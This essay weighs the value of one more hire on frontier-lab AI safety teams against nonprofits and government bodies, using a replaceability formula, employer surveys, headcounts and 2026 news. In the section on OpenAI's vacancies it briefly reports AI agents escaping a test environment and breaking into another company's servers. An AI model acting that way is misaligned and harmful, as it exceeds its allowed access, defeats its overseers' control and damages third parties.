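# Are frontier lab safety teams short of talent? The value of one more safety hire

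## How to calculate what one more hire changes

A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable AI models. Three of them, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, employ safety teams whose main task is to reduce severe risks from the company's own AI systems or from future ones. Nonprofits and government bodies work on the same risks, usually with less money. People who want to reduce these risks disagree about whether the labs' teams are short of suitable people and which kind of employer gains more from one extra hire.

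Much of the debate comes from effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and especially from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. The debate centers on counterfactual value, the difference between what happens if a person takes a job and what happens if they do not. This difference is smaller than the person's output whenever someone else would have done part of the work. Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would have done the work.

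Suppose an engineer has two offers. One is from a lab's safety team, where she might study how to make models behave as intended or help design the company's rules for releasing them. The other is from a small outside organization. This could be a nonprofit that develops tests for dangerous capabilities, such as METR or Apollo Research, or a government body with both research and governance posts, such as the UK AI Security Institute. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (80,000 Hours, 2023) lists all of these as serious options. She may well produce more at the lab, which has stronger models and a larger computing budget. But the two employers will respond differently if she declines, and that can matter more than the difference in her output.

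### Who is displaced if she joins

A team is talent-constrained if it has money and permission to hire but too few candidates who meet its standard. If a qualified candidate turns such a team down, the post stays empty, so she displaces nobody by accepting. The programmer and blogger Ben Kuhn calls this "threshold hiring", meaning that the firm takes everyone above a bar. He argues in *Replaceability arguments are overblown* that such a firm has fewer resources when a qualified person doesn't join.

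A headcount-constrained team has suitable candidates but no permission or budget for more posts. If she accepts a post there, she displaces the runner-up, who would have got it if she had declined. The team is the same size either way, so her acceptance changes only who fills the post.

The third possibility is a supervision-constrained team, which has posts and candidates but too few senior people to direct and train new hires. A junior recruit to such a team takes up a senior researcher's time that would have gone to another junior's project or to the senior researcher's own. An experienced recruit who can run projects and direct others lets the team take on more people.

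These three conditions are easy to confuse from the outside because each can lead an employer to complain of a shortage while rejecting good applicants. In 2018, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) ran a recruitment round in which more than a hundred applicants had very strong résumés, but it gave trials to only 12 and hired five. Benjamin Todd, then head of 80,000 Hours, discussed the case in Koehler, Todd and colleagues' podcast *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (2020). He thought the result suggested that the grantmaker lacked people who could start useful research at once, but granted that training takes a lot of resources and that he did not know the grantmaker's reasons. The round therefore fits a shortage of talent and a shortage of supervision about equally well.

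The term "talent constrained" has added to the confusion. *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'*, from 80,000 Hours, uses it to describe an employer to whom a potential recruit would contribute more by taking the job than by earning money elsewhere and donating it. This definition compares labour with cash and doesn't address whether anyone else could fill the post. The article also points out that an organisation can have enough talent and funding but still be unable to grow because managers are the bottleneck. Conditions can also change quickly. Some posts that had been hard to fill a couple of years earlier were drawing so many good applicants that employers could not tell the top ones apart.

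### The formula

Six quantities are enough to put the engineer's choice into one line:

value of joining = v − q(r − d) − m + s

Here v is the new hire's output in the post, and q is the chance that somebody else would fill the post if she didn't. The runner-up would produce r in the post, or d elsewhere if displaced. The output lost to supervising her is m. The term s covers everything else that changes because she joined, including her influence on colleagues, what she learns for later jobs, and any harm she does by helping the company advance.

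The middle term, q(r − d), accounts for what would have happened to the post without her. If it would have stayed empty (probability 1 − q), her joining adds v. If the runner-up would have filled it (probability q), her joining adds v, removes r and adds the d that the runner-up now produces elsewhere. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives v − q(r − d). On a talent-constrained team, q is near 0, so the middle term is close to zero. On a headcount-constrained team, q is near 1, so her joining adds roughly her lead over the runner-up plus what the runner-up produces elsewhere. If the two are equally good, that is just d, which is the same as adding one worker to the runner-up's next-best employer.

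A hire's value should be net of the time a manager spends supervising them. *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* (80,000 Hours, 2019) gives a hypothetical case in which every recruit takes up $100,000 of a manager's time a year. Candidate A produces $150,000 a year, B $110,000 and C $100,000. After subtracting the manager's time, A adds $50,000, B $10,000 and C nothing. A's output is only 36% above B's, but A's net contribution is five times as large. This is one reason a team with plenty of competent applicants might leave a post empty, since C isn't worth hiring at any salary. If the runner-up would also have needed a manager, r has to be net of that cost too. Otherwise the calculation subtracts hours from the engineer's value that the team would have spent anyway.

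80,000 Hours also subtracts salary. Salary matters more for a grant-funded nonprofit, whose donors could have spent the money on something else, than for a lab that pays its staff out of commercial funds. It can be included in s with the other side effects.

### An invented example

This example uses made-up numbers, measured in arbitrary units of useful safety work, and sets m and s to zero. It compares two scenarios that differ only in what displaced runners-up do. In the first, they find useful work elsewhere, worth 6 for the lab's runner-up and 3 for the nonprofit's. In the second, they leave the field, so d is zero.

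| | v | r | q | Value if runner-ups do useful work elsewhere | Value if runner-ups leave the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | 10 | 9 | 0.9 | 7.3 | 1.9 |
| Nonprofit | 8 | 5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 5.5 |

The first sum is 10 − 0.9 × (9 − 6) = 7.3 for the lab and 8 − 0.5 × (5 − 3) = 7.0 for the nonprofit, so the lab's result is slightly higher. If d is zero, the sums become 10 − 0.9 × 9 = 1.9 for the lab and 8 − 0.5 × 5 = 5.5 for the nonprofit, so the nonprofit's result is much higher.

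The ranking flips because the lab's total depends much more on what the displaced runner-up does next. Of the lab's 7.3, 1.9 is the engineer's own improvement on what would have happened in the post, and 5.4 is work the runner-up does elsewhere. At the nonprofit, the runner-up's work elsewhere accounts for only 1.5 of the 7.0, because the nonprofit would often have found nobody else and its runner-up was much weaker. If every displaced runner-up has the same chance of finding the work assumed in the first version, that chance must exceed about 92% for the lab to stay ahead.

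A lower q could also favor the lab. If displaced runners-up do leave the field, but the lab, like the nonprofit, would fail to fill the post half the time, then joining the lab is worth 10 − 0.5 × 9 = 5.5, the same as joining the nonprofit. Any lower chance of filling the post makes the lab the better choice. It is therefore more useful for the engineer to find out whether safety teams actually leave posts empty than to refine the estimate of her own talent.

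### From MacAskill's charity worker to Todd's retraction

The philosopher William MacAskill wrote the best-known academic version of the argument. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), he imagined a graduate named Sophie who could save ten lives a week as a charity worker. Charity jobs are competitive, so if Sophie didn't take the job, someone slightly less efficient would take it and save nine. By taking it, she saves only one extra life a week. MacAskill used this to argue that a graduate could usually do more good by taking a lucrative job and donating, since the next person in line for that job would probably have kept the money.

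In the terms above, Sophie's case has v = 10, r = 9, q = 1 and d = 0, so somebody else would certainly fill the post, and the person she displaces does nothing of value. Those are the least favourable settings, and MacAskill does not use them throughout. When he compares the two careers overall, he assumes that half of the benefit from the charity job would have happened anyway, not nine-tenths, and he acknowledges in a footnote that replacement can be considerably more complex.

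Todd's thesis *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (2012) criticised what it called the Simple Analysis, which compares a person only with their immediate replacement. The displaced candidate takes another job and displaces someone there, who displaces someone else in turn. Todd called this the Iteration Effect. Because of it, d in the formula is itself a counterfactual value, with its own q and runner-up. Suppose that the lab's displaced runner-up moves to a post where she produces 6, but that this post had a 90% chance of going to someone who would have produced 5 and who now leaves the field. Then d is 6 − 0.9 × 5 = 1.5, and joining the lab is worth about 3.3 instead of 7.3. A high estimate of d is therefore only safe in a field with vacancies further down the chain.

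By 2015 Todd thought the idea of replaceability had done some damage, because people were using it to dismiss the harm in harmful jobs and to talk themselves out of good ones. In 80,000 Hours' *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015), Todd gave three reasons why the correction is usually smaller than people suppose, and each relaxes one of the assumptions in Sophie's case. The employer may find nobody else at the same salary, so q is below 1. The person with the offer was the top candidate, often by a wide margin, so r is well below v. And the runner-up is free to do good elsewhere, so d is above zero. Todd added that even a correction of half leaves half of a large benefit. The article ends by apologizing for the "misleadingly simple" version that 80,000 Hours had sometimes presented, and it advises readers to ask the employer what they would do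 without them.

Five years later Todd argued that two of these effects offset each other. If plenty of people could do the job, taking it frees one of them for other work; if nobody else could, the person who takes it has the full impact. This offset depends on organisations having room for more people. Arden Koehler, who was interviewing Todd, raised the case where there are only a hundred openings for really useful work and all of them are taken, so the runner-up has no other such job to go to. Todd agreed that this makes the person in the post more replaceable, though the runner-up could still at least donate from an ordinary job. This case roughly matches the second column of results in the worked example.

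Todd's broader view in 2020 was that replaceability might cut a person's impact by something like 50%, and that this is small compared with the uncertainty about how good the organisation is or how well the person fits. That is persuasive for someone choosing between medicine and AI research, but less so for the engineer, because both of her offers are in the same field and her output would be similar in each. A correction that cuts one offer's value by 81% and the other's by 31%, as in the pessimistic version above, can easily decide between them.

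The gap in ability between the top two candidates depends on how ability varies among applicants. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) describes a spreadsheet simulation of this gap. If ability follows a normal distribution, as height roughly does, the gap shrinks as the number of applicants grows and levels out at about 0.3 standard deviations. If ability follows a log-normal distribution, in which a few people far exceed the rest, as with citation counts, the gap grows with the number of applicants, so the top candidate is harder to replace in a larger round.

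80,000 Hours was very unsure which distribution describes real jobs, and the result is sensitive to that choice. With a moderately thinner tail, the gap stops growing. Employers' errors in judging candidates narrow it further. The number of people hired also matters, because in the log-normal simulation the tenth and eleventh applicants differed by only a twentieth as much as the first and second. If a lab makes ten offers in one round and someone declines, the eleventh applicant gets in. The lab loses almost nothing if that person was ranked tenth but much more if she was ranked first, and candidates may not know where they ranked.

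### Harmful work and useful work

In its review of jobs at AI companies, 80,000 Hours argued that the large number of other applicants is a weak excuse for doing slightly harmful work there. A job offer is a reason to believe that the person will do the work better than the next candidate, which is bad if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring suggest that the companies are short of talent, so an extra worker means extra work gets done. Replaceability is also usually too hard to model to count as an important factor. And common-sense morality counts against doing harmful work, even if someone else would otherwise do it.

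This reply accounts for how much work people do but not how they do it. A safety-conscious engineer in a capabilities role might build the system more safely than the runner-up would have. She might also cooperate more readily with the safety team, or raise her concerns with leadership. If such effects outweigh the extra progress she makes, she does less harm than the runner-up would have. MacAskill made a similar case for an altruistic engineer at a petrochemical company, who might find ways to reduce emissions slightly. This is a real possibility and belongs in s, but the same argument would excuse nearly any job, so a person should have specific evidence before entering a large number.

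The reply's point about offers also applies to useful work, such as a job on a safety team, but with the sign reversed, because being better than the runner-up is now a good thing. However, an offer shows only that v exceeds r, and the difference may be small when a lab hires many people at once.

The point about pay applies poorly to lab safety teams. Labs pay what they must to attract people who can build commercial models, so a high salary on the safety team may reflect that market rather than the team's own vacancies. A company can badly need engineers while holding its safety team to a fixed number of posts, in which case the displaced runner-up may still join the company in another role. 80,000 Hours had heard of companies suggesting that applicants for risk-reducing roles try out for other roles. If the runner-up then speeds up the development of dangerous systems, d is negative. If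 d is −2 in the example, joining the lab is worth 10 − 0.9 × (9 + 2) = 0.1. A better argument for low q, from the same 80,000 Hours review, is that safety roles can be very hard to fill because they require great skill, sometimes years of experience, and a close understanding of the risks.

Someone who ignores replaceability because it is hard to model assumes that all of a job's effects are theirs. That assumption is cautious when the job is harmful but flattering when it is useful. The moral argument for ignoring replaceability doesn't apply to useful jobs either. There may be a duty not to do harm that somebody else would have done, but there is no matching duty to do good personally when somebody else would have done it just as well.

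### What employers said a hire was worth

Before these distinctions were common, 80,000 Hours tried to estimate the value of a hire by asking employers. *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) and *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) report its surveys of leaders in effective altruism. In both years it asked them much the same question: how much money would their organisation need today to make up for a typical recent hire being unavailable, to it or to anyone else, for three years?

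| | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Senior hire, median | $1,000,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Senior hire, 10th to 90th percentile | $500,000 to $19 million | $380,000 to $20 million |
| Junior hire, median | $250,000 | $450,000 |
| Junior hire, 10th to 90th percentile | $30,000 to $1 million | $60,000 to $3.2 million |

Between 23 and 27 people answered each version. Almost all worked at nonprofits or university institutes. The 2018 sample of 37 included one person from DeepMind and one from OpenAI, and Anthropic did not yet exist. For a while, people cited the figures as evidence that good people were worth far more to these causes than donations.

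The answers cannot support that conclusion, as 80,000 Hours itself later stressed. The question was about existing staff, whose employer had already paid to find, vet and partly train them, so the answers overstate what a new recruit is worth. It also didn't mention a runner-up, so respondents were pricing something close to v, and an organisation with an excellent second choice could honestly have named a huge sum. Some respondents may also have undervalued money, since an employer that can raise funds whenever it likes loses little by giving up a donation.

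80,000 Hours also believed that most respondents had thought about their answers for only a couple of minutes, and that mistakes were probably pushing the estimates up. For example, respondents could easily forget that losing a recruit also frees up a manager's time. Other errors pushed the estimates down, because a junior hire who later becomes a manager may do most of their good in years that the question left out. In 2019, 80,000 Hours advised readers not to rely on the numbers when choosing a career.

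A later survey produced figures closer to the formula's inputs. In 2024 the research organisation Rethink Priorities surveyed 25 leaders at a meeting of effective altruist organisations. On average, they estimated that having to hire their second choice instead of their first would cost $88,737 for a junior post and $455,278 for a senior one, while leaving the post empty would cost $272,222 and $1,450,000 respectively. On those averages, the runner-up supplies roughly two-thirds of the value of filling the post. For junior posts, however, the median value of the runner-up was only $95,000, which Rethink Priorities thought might be close to what a hire costs. An employer in that position could sensibly leave the post empty, so q may be lower than the number of applicants suggests.

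Some respondents found these questions too difficult, and most were thinking of small movement-building organisations, so their answers may be a poor guide to a lab's research team. Those answers are still the closest thing to a measured value of r. If the lab's runner-up in the example produces two-thirds of what the engineer would, instead of nine-tenths, joining the lab is worth 4.0 rather than 1.9 when displaced candidates leave the field. That is still less than the nonprofit's 5.5. Joining the lab would be worth as much only if the lab failed to fill such a post about one time in three.

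## What limits the safety teams at the labs

In February 2025 Rohin Shah, who leads the AGI Safety and Alignment Team at Google DeepMind, wrote in a hiring post that people were "by far our biggest resource bottleneck". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI about as capable as people at most tasks.) He wrote that none of the team's projects was short of compute and that he did not expect that to change. In a footnote, he said that for growth of up to 25%, he expected a given percentage increase in staff to have about ten times the impact of the same percentage increase in compute. If the team grew by more than that in a short time, the next hire could do more harm than good.

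If we assume that doubling both staff and compute would double the team's output, we can use the ratio to get a rough value for v, the new hire's output. The gains from 1% more staff and 1% more compute must then add up to 1%, and a ratio of ten to one splits that into about 0.91% and 0.09%. So the next hire would produce about 91% as much as the average member. This is probably too high, because it leaves out the time senior people spend on newcomers, and that time may be why Shah warned against growing too fast.

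However, the ratio compares staff with compute, and a person choosing between two employers needs to compare staff with staff. A nonprofit could have an even more lopsided ratio. The ratio also doesn't measure q, the chance that someone else would fill the post. A manager with plenty of good candidates but no approved posts could also call people the bottleneck. Shah was also recruiting, and managers are less likely to say that their team could manage without another hire when they are trying to attract applicants.

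Other details in the post give mixed evidence about q. Shah expected competition for the roles. He planned to keep the applications for further hiring that year and thought another public round unlikely, so the team would have had runners-up to consider. But he also wrote that people often overestimate what the team is looking for, so some suitable people may not have applied. Even research scientists did not need a PhD if they could show comparable skill.

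The team advertised again in July 2026. Google DeepMind said its process starts with a CV and a short note, which staff read themselves, followed by a brief screening interview. A "fairly small number" of candidates then have about four more interviews, and a "very small number" go on to meet individual teams. The process usually takes at least a couple of months. The team says its principle is to hire excellent people and then adapt the work to them. That sounds like Kuhn's threshold hiring, in which the employer takes everyone above a bar, although the team acknowledges in a footnote that it has less flexibility than it used to because it has taken on more ongoing duties.

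A steep funnel like this could reflect a shortage of either good applicants or positions, and the July post doesn't give the number of applicants, offers or unfilled positions. The most useful figure would be how many people pass the interviews but don't match with a team. If that happens often, the shortage is of positions. A candidate could reasonably ask about this before accepting an offer.

The July post also says it is plausible that nobody else would have done much of the team's recent work, including early tests for dangerous capabilities and a method for measuring AI progress over several years. Even if this is right, it concerns what would be lost without the whole team. If one member had declined an offer, a runner-up might have joined and done much the same work under the same leaders. The claim does help in estimating d, the value of what a displaced runner-up does elsewhere.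 If other employers neglect this kind of work, the runner-up will probably do something different, and whether that is worse depends on how good the neglected work was.

### Scarce supervisors and fixed headcounts

MATS Research, which runs a fellowship program for people entering AI safety, interviewed a wider group of employers in the last quarter of 2025. Its interviewer, John Teichman, spoke to 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at labs, nonprofits, companies, think tanks and government bodies. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field and wrote up its impressions, mostly without counting how many people held each view. Few of the interviews were about governance jobs. MATS also has a stake in its conclusion that fellowships play a crucial part in hiring.

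The interviewees complained most about a lack of senior researchers who could supervise others. Each can mentor only a few juniors well, so even organisations with money to spend turn promising juniors away. These organisations look for people who can set their own research direction and need little management. Because a bad hire would use up scarce supervision, they also rely heavily on references from researchers they already trust. One complaint was that "every professor says their students are brilliant", so they give ordinary academic references little weight.

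Some of the apparent shortage of talent therefore comes from employers' difficulty in telling which applicants are good. Interviewees said that a three-month fellowship is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Some wanted longer trials, while others wanted four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people. An employer that can't identify its best applicants may leave a post empty while several people who could have done the job work elsewhere. q is low for those people, but only if they can find a way to prove themselves.

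Some larger, well-established organisations clearly had the capacity to grow, but internal rules on allocating headcount prevented it. MATS does not name them, though the description would fit a government body or a safety team inside Google. If a lab's safety team is limited in this way, a new hire mostly takes a place that the runner-up would have filled, even if the team's leader wants more people.

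Shah wrote in 2025 that around ten members of Google DeepMind's safety team did substantial mentoring outside the company, and that over the previous year they had supervised about 50 external researchers, or about five each, who produced about 25 papers. These figures make it hard to believe that a lack of supervision alone kept the team small. Its budget, its number of approved posts or its hiring standard must have mattered too. The figures don't prove that the team could have absorbed 50 more staff, because advising a fellow on a single project takes less time than managing an employee for years.

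The type of job also matters. MATS distinguishes research jobs at the labs, where people test new safety methods, from implementation jobs, where they build those methods into products. Implementation involves trade-offs, because a change that reduces a model's harmful answers must not make it worse at coding or following instructions. Nobody can study this work properly outside a lab, and it requires senior engineering skills that people usually acquire over years in industry. Labs mostly fill these jobs with their own engineers, who already know the company's systems.

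When an outsider applies for an implementation job, the runner-up is therefore often a strong engineer who already works at the company. If the outsider takes the job, that engineer stays on ordinary product work, so r is high and d is zero or negative. An outsider has a better case for taking a research job, or an implementation job that needs something the company's engineers lack, such as experience in evaluating language models. The balance is also shifting toward implementation. Google DeepMind's team said in July 2026 that it expected to spend a growing share of its effort on putting its research into practice.

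### How many people the labs employ on safety

The best-known recent count is in Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson's *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026). According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, Olson counted about 373 people working full-time on safety out of more than 11,000 staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%.

Mentat also cites reports of roughly 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. If these numbers and Olson's total use the same definition, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have about 170 between them. But the definitions may well differ. Mentat points out that the count leaves "safety" undefined, and the word could cover research on making models behave as intended, attacks on a model to find its weaknesses, moderation of users' content, and policy work.

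Shah's estimates are a reason to doubt that the definitions match. In early 2025 he thought that Anthropic's safety team was probably much larger than Google DeepMind's, and that OpenAI's had been about the size of Google DeepMind's before people started to leave. According to the figures reported a year later, OpenAI employs more safety staff than the other two combined. OpenAI may have hired very quickly, but it seems at least as likely that it defines safety work more broadly. The figure of 200 is therefore a poor guide to the size of the team that someone worried about severe risks would join.

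These numbers don't settle whether the teams lack talent, because a company that couldn't find safety researchers and one that didn't want to pay for them would both employ few. They do show that fast growth would be awkward. According to Mentat, reports in March 2026 said OpenAI planned to nearly double its total staff within the year. The safety staff would have to double too to keep its share, which is four times the growth that Shah thought his own team could absorb before new people might start to get in the way.

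Pay is slightly better evidence of a shortage. In late 2025 OpenAI advertised for a Head of Preparedness, to prepare the company for risks from more powerful models, at a salary high enough to attract press attention. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Recruits Anthropic AI Safety Veteran Amid Senior Staff Departures*, the job went to Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on safety at Anthropic. The offer suggests that OpenAI found suitable people scarce at that level and was willing to pay for one. But the hire moved an experienced person from one safety team to another, so the gain to the field depends on who took over at Anthropic and how much more Scandinaro could do at OpenAI. The offer is almost no evidence of whether OpenAI would struggle to fill an ordinary research post.

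### The vacancies at OpenAI

OpenAI lost several safety staff in the autumn of 2026. David Robinson, who had led the safety reports for 12 product launches, resigned after three and a half years. He wrote in *The Atlantic* on October 3 that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from launch to launch left too little room for care (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Robinson then told NPR's Scott Simon that OpenAI's culture was broken (*Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026).

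Around the same time, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The researchers gave a different account, which the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator, and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought in METR after a group of its own AI agents escaped a test environment in July and broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI denied that the dismissals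 were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but gave few specifics.

Four people would be about 2% of a safety staff of 200, so the drop in headcount alone hardly changes the value of the next hire. The lost experience matters more. Someone who has led a dozen launch reports knows which questions to ask, and a recruit with two years' experience can't replace that knowledge. If senior people leave faster than they arrive, those who remain also have less time to train anyone, which raises m, the burden of supervising a junior hire.

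How much opportunity a vacancy offers depends on why it exists. If OpenAI's account is right, the three posts are ordinary vacancies, and a successor who follows the company's rules on information can do the whole job. If the researchers' account is right, the successor will have the same job but less freedom to talk to outsiders, and will know what happened to the last person who tried. Any successor, however able, would face the pace of launches that Robinson complained about.

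Even if the gloomier account is right, there is an argument for joining, because public disputes may put other candidates off. Suppose they cut the chance that somebody else would fill the post from 90% to 50%. In the earlier invented example, where displaced runners-up leave the field, that raises the value of joining the lab from 1.9 to 5.5. If the job has also become 30% less useful, so that the hire produces 7 instead of 10 and the runner-up 6.3 instead of 9, joining is still worth about 3.9. The job's usefulness would have to fall by almost two-thirds before joining the troubled team was worth less than joining the popular one.

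The weak point of this argument is its assumption about other candidates. A famous company paying high salaries may get as many applicants as before, but ones who are less likely to speak up. Then q would stay at 90%, and the loss of influence would only reduce the job's value. A candidate who would speak up might differ more from the runner-up, which counts in favour of joining, but she might also last only a year. Before accepting, she could ask whether the company has refilled the posts, whether the new people still work with METR, and whether it has kept its promise to let outside safety monitors in, which the three researchers urged it to do.

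Access to compute may also limit safety teams at some labs. Current and former employees told the *Financial Times* in early 2026 that OpenAI's researchers increasingly had to compete for computing credits and executives' approval, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that foundational research still received most of the company's compute. The dispute was about long-term research in general, not safety in particular, but it is a reason not to assume that Shah's remark about ample compute at Google DeepMind applies to every lab.

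### What automation does to junior and senior hires

Shah's comparison of staff with compute also dates from before AI agents did much research. In 2025 more compute mainly meant larger experiments, but now it also provides labour from AI agents. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $550,000 over 230 working days. The heaviest users used up to $23,000 worth a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). Google DeepMind's team wrote in July 2026 that most of the basic facts in its 2025 post still held, but it did not repeat the ten-to-one ratio, and there is good reason to think the ratio has fallen.

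How far the agents can replace a junior colleague depends on the task. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 the agents completed, without human help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. High-level planning was a small part of their work, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reported, and more than half of the longer tasks that succeeded over the previous six months needed a person to step in at least once.

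Anthropic reported a similar change in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. It estimated that its model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The company based the estimate on ratings by its own models, and people supervised the work. METR spent August to October inside Anthropic and estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as before, with AI responsible for roughly 80% of the speedup. According to a summary by Globaia, the gain came mainly from AI helping researchers rather than working alone.

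All these figures cover AI research in general. Safety research may be harder to automate where success is difficult to measure, or easier where it consists of running many similar tests. Either way, AI help is most useful to people who know what to ask for. Interviewees in the MATS study said senior engineers got far more out of coding agents than juniors did, because they could recognize and fix badly designed code. Juniors often accepted it, and somebody had to rewrite it later. So v goes up for a senior hire, while a junior may add less and take more time to supervise. Juniors also now compete with agents for senior researchers' time, and the agents have been improving faster than most recruits do.

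All of Google DeepMind's engineering interviews allow coding agents, and the team expects most candidates who choose not to use them to fail. A young engineer who directs agents well and catches their mistakes may be worth more than an older one who does neither, so age and job title aren't decisive. The ability to carry out somebody else's plan competently has lost value. Labs still wanted people with that skill in late 2025, but MATS's interviewees expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years. Most of the technical organisations expected to need more people who could start new lines of research within two years.

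The best remaining argument for a junior hire is that she can become one of the senior people the labs are short of. In the formula, this value belongs in s, along with her other long-term effects, and it could easily exceed the value of her first year's work. But if she needs four years to become a good supervisor, and by then agents can do most of the work she would have supervised, the lab will have trained her for a job that has changed. She would do well to choose the post where she will make real research decisions soonest, even if another team is better known.

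## What limits nonprofits and government bodies

A smaller organisation may let the engineer make real decisions sooner, but how much it gains from her depends on what it is short of. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, goes through the shortages role by role. Understaffed organisations can have quite different problems. One can't find anyone to manage its researchers, while the law stops another from hiring most of the people who would like to work there.

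The review draws on posts and documents from about the previous three years, interviews with five senior operations professionals, and conversations with several other people in the field. Its author had been around AI safety for only four months, and warned that much of the evidence came from a few prolific sources, especially MATS and staff at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. The review therefore partly repeats the MATS interviews, so agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than it looks.

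### Many juniors, few people to direct them

Junior researchers are not scarce. The review projected that fellowships, which train newcomers through short research projects, would produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026. That is five to seven times the number of full-time safety staff that Olson counted at four AI companies. Some people may complete more than one fellowship, and others will leave the field. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, but the share across all programs could well be lower. Even if only half stay, the fellowships will add at least a thousand junior researchers in one year.

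These people need supervision. A year's graduates would require 400 to 500 mentors if each mentor took on five, as members of Shah's team did with outside researchers. According to the review, research managers, who direct other people's projects, were particularly hard to hire. A good research manager doesn't have to be a great researcher. An applicant who would be one of many adequate researchers might therefore do more good as a manager, because fewer people could fill that job.

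Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, yet many also leave places unfilled. They apparently work more like Kuhn's threshold employers than like employers with a fixed number of posts. But they can't apply the threshold precisely, because even the best assessments predict job performance only moderately well, and staff at the most popular programs have thousands of applications to read. Some applicants they reject are probably as good as some they accept. When a nonprofit advertises a junior research post, it can expect a runner-up about as good as its first choice, so r is close to v.

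*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that very few programs teach information security to people entering AI safety, although regulators and other policy bodies need security skills and nearly half of the lab vacancies on the 80,000 Hours job board required them. The author was unsure how long the shortage would last, given how good Anthropic's Mythos model had become at hacking.

### How a post with hundreds of applicants stays empty

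Operations staff handle contracts, payroll, recruitment and internal systems. Nonprofits can usually hire finance and legal staff who know nothing about AI safety, but program managers usually need to understand the field. Senior posts such as head of operations are especially hard to fill. Anecdotally, many of these generalist vacancies attract hundreds of applicants, but almost none meet the organisation's expectations.

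Suppose a nonprofit wants a head of operations who has managed a growing organisation and also knows AI safety well. If one applicant in 20 has the experience, one in 20 has the knowledge, and the two are unrelated, then only one in 400 has both. A hiring round with 300 applicants would include an average of 0.75 suitable people. The real odds may be worse, because people with one quality seem less likely to have the other. Employers mostly find juniors who share their mission or experienced managers who don't.

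The number of applicants is therefore a poor guide to q, the chance that someone else would fill the post. Suitable people may exist even when q is low. Most fellowships select for research skills, so a generalist has few ways to learn about the field or show commitment to it, and often needs personal connections to get a first job. Some employers may also be asking for too much. An experienced manager might learn enough about AI safety in a few months, and a long search has drawbacks too.

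A vacancy can lose an organization much more than the missing person's own work. Without someone to run recruitment and payroll, a small nonprofit may be unable to take on researchers it could afford. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a new head of operations would produce 6 units of value herself and allow the nonprofit to hire four researchers who would produce 5 each. The researchers would otherwise have done work worth perhaps 3 each, so her arrival adds 6 + 4 × (5 − 3) = 14 units, rather than the 26 that the five of them produce together.

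The runner-up might have made the same four hires possible. If he would have produced 4 himself, r is 12. If he also has no useful work elsewhere, her joining is worth 14 − 12q, where q is the chance that the nonprofit would have filled the post without her. That comes to 14 if the post would have stayed empty, 8 if the nonprofit had an even chance of filling it, and 3.2 if the chance was 90%. So a post that holds up other hires while it is empty is a great opportunity only if it is also hard to fill. If the nonprofit would have found someone six months later, she has brought the growth forward by six months and shouldn't count the years that follow.

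### Money or people

It is hard to tell whether nonprofits are short of money or of people, partly because some miss out on grants when funders have too few staff to consider them. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an estimate by Julian Hazell, a former Coefficient Giving grantmaker, that 30 to 60 grantmakers worldwide work on AI safety and distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year. If the total were $300 million, that would be an average of $5 million to $10 million each. Hazell said that these teams often pass up promising opportunities because they lack capacity. Jake Mendel, who works on technical AI safety grants at Coefficient Giving, wrote that when it isn't doing something people wish it would, the reason is often that staff have no time to think about it.

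Some nonprofits are short of money. Coefficient Giving probably provides well over half of the philanthropic money for AI safety, and it doesn't fund entire categories of projects. An organisation in one of those categories may have excellent candidates and no way to pay them. Philanthropic funding could grow quickly, though. In April 2026 a prediction market gave an 84% chance that Anthropic would list its shares by the end of March 2027, and according to the review, a listing was likely to bring in far more money than the field was ready to manage.

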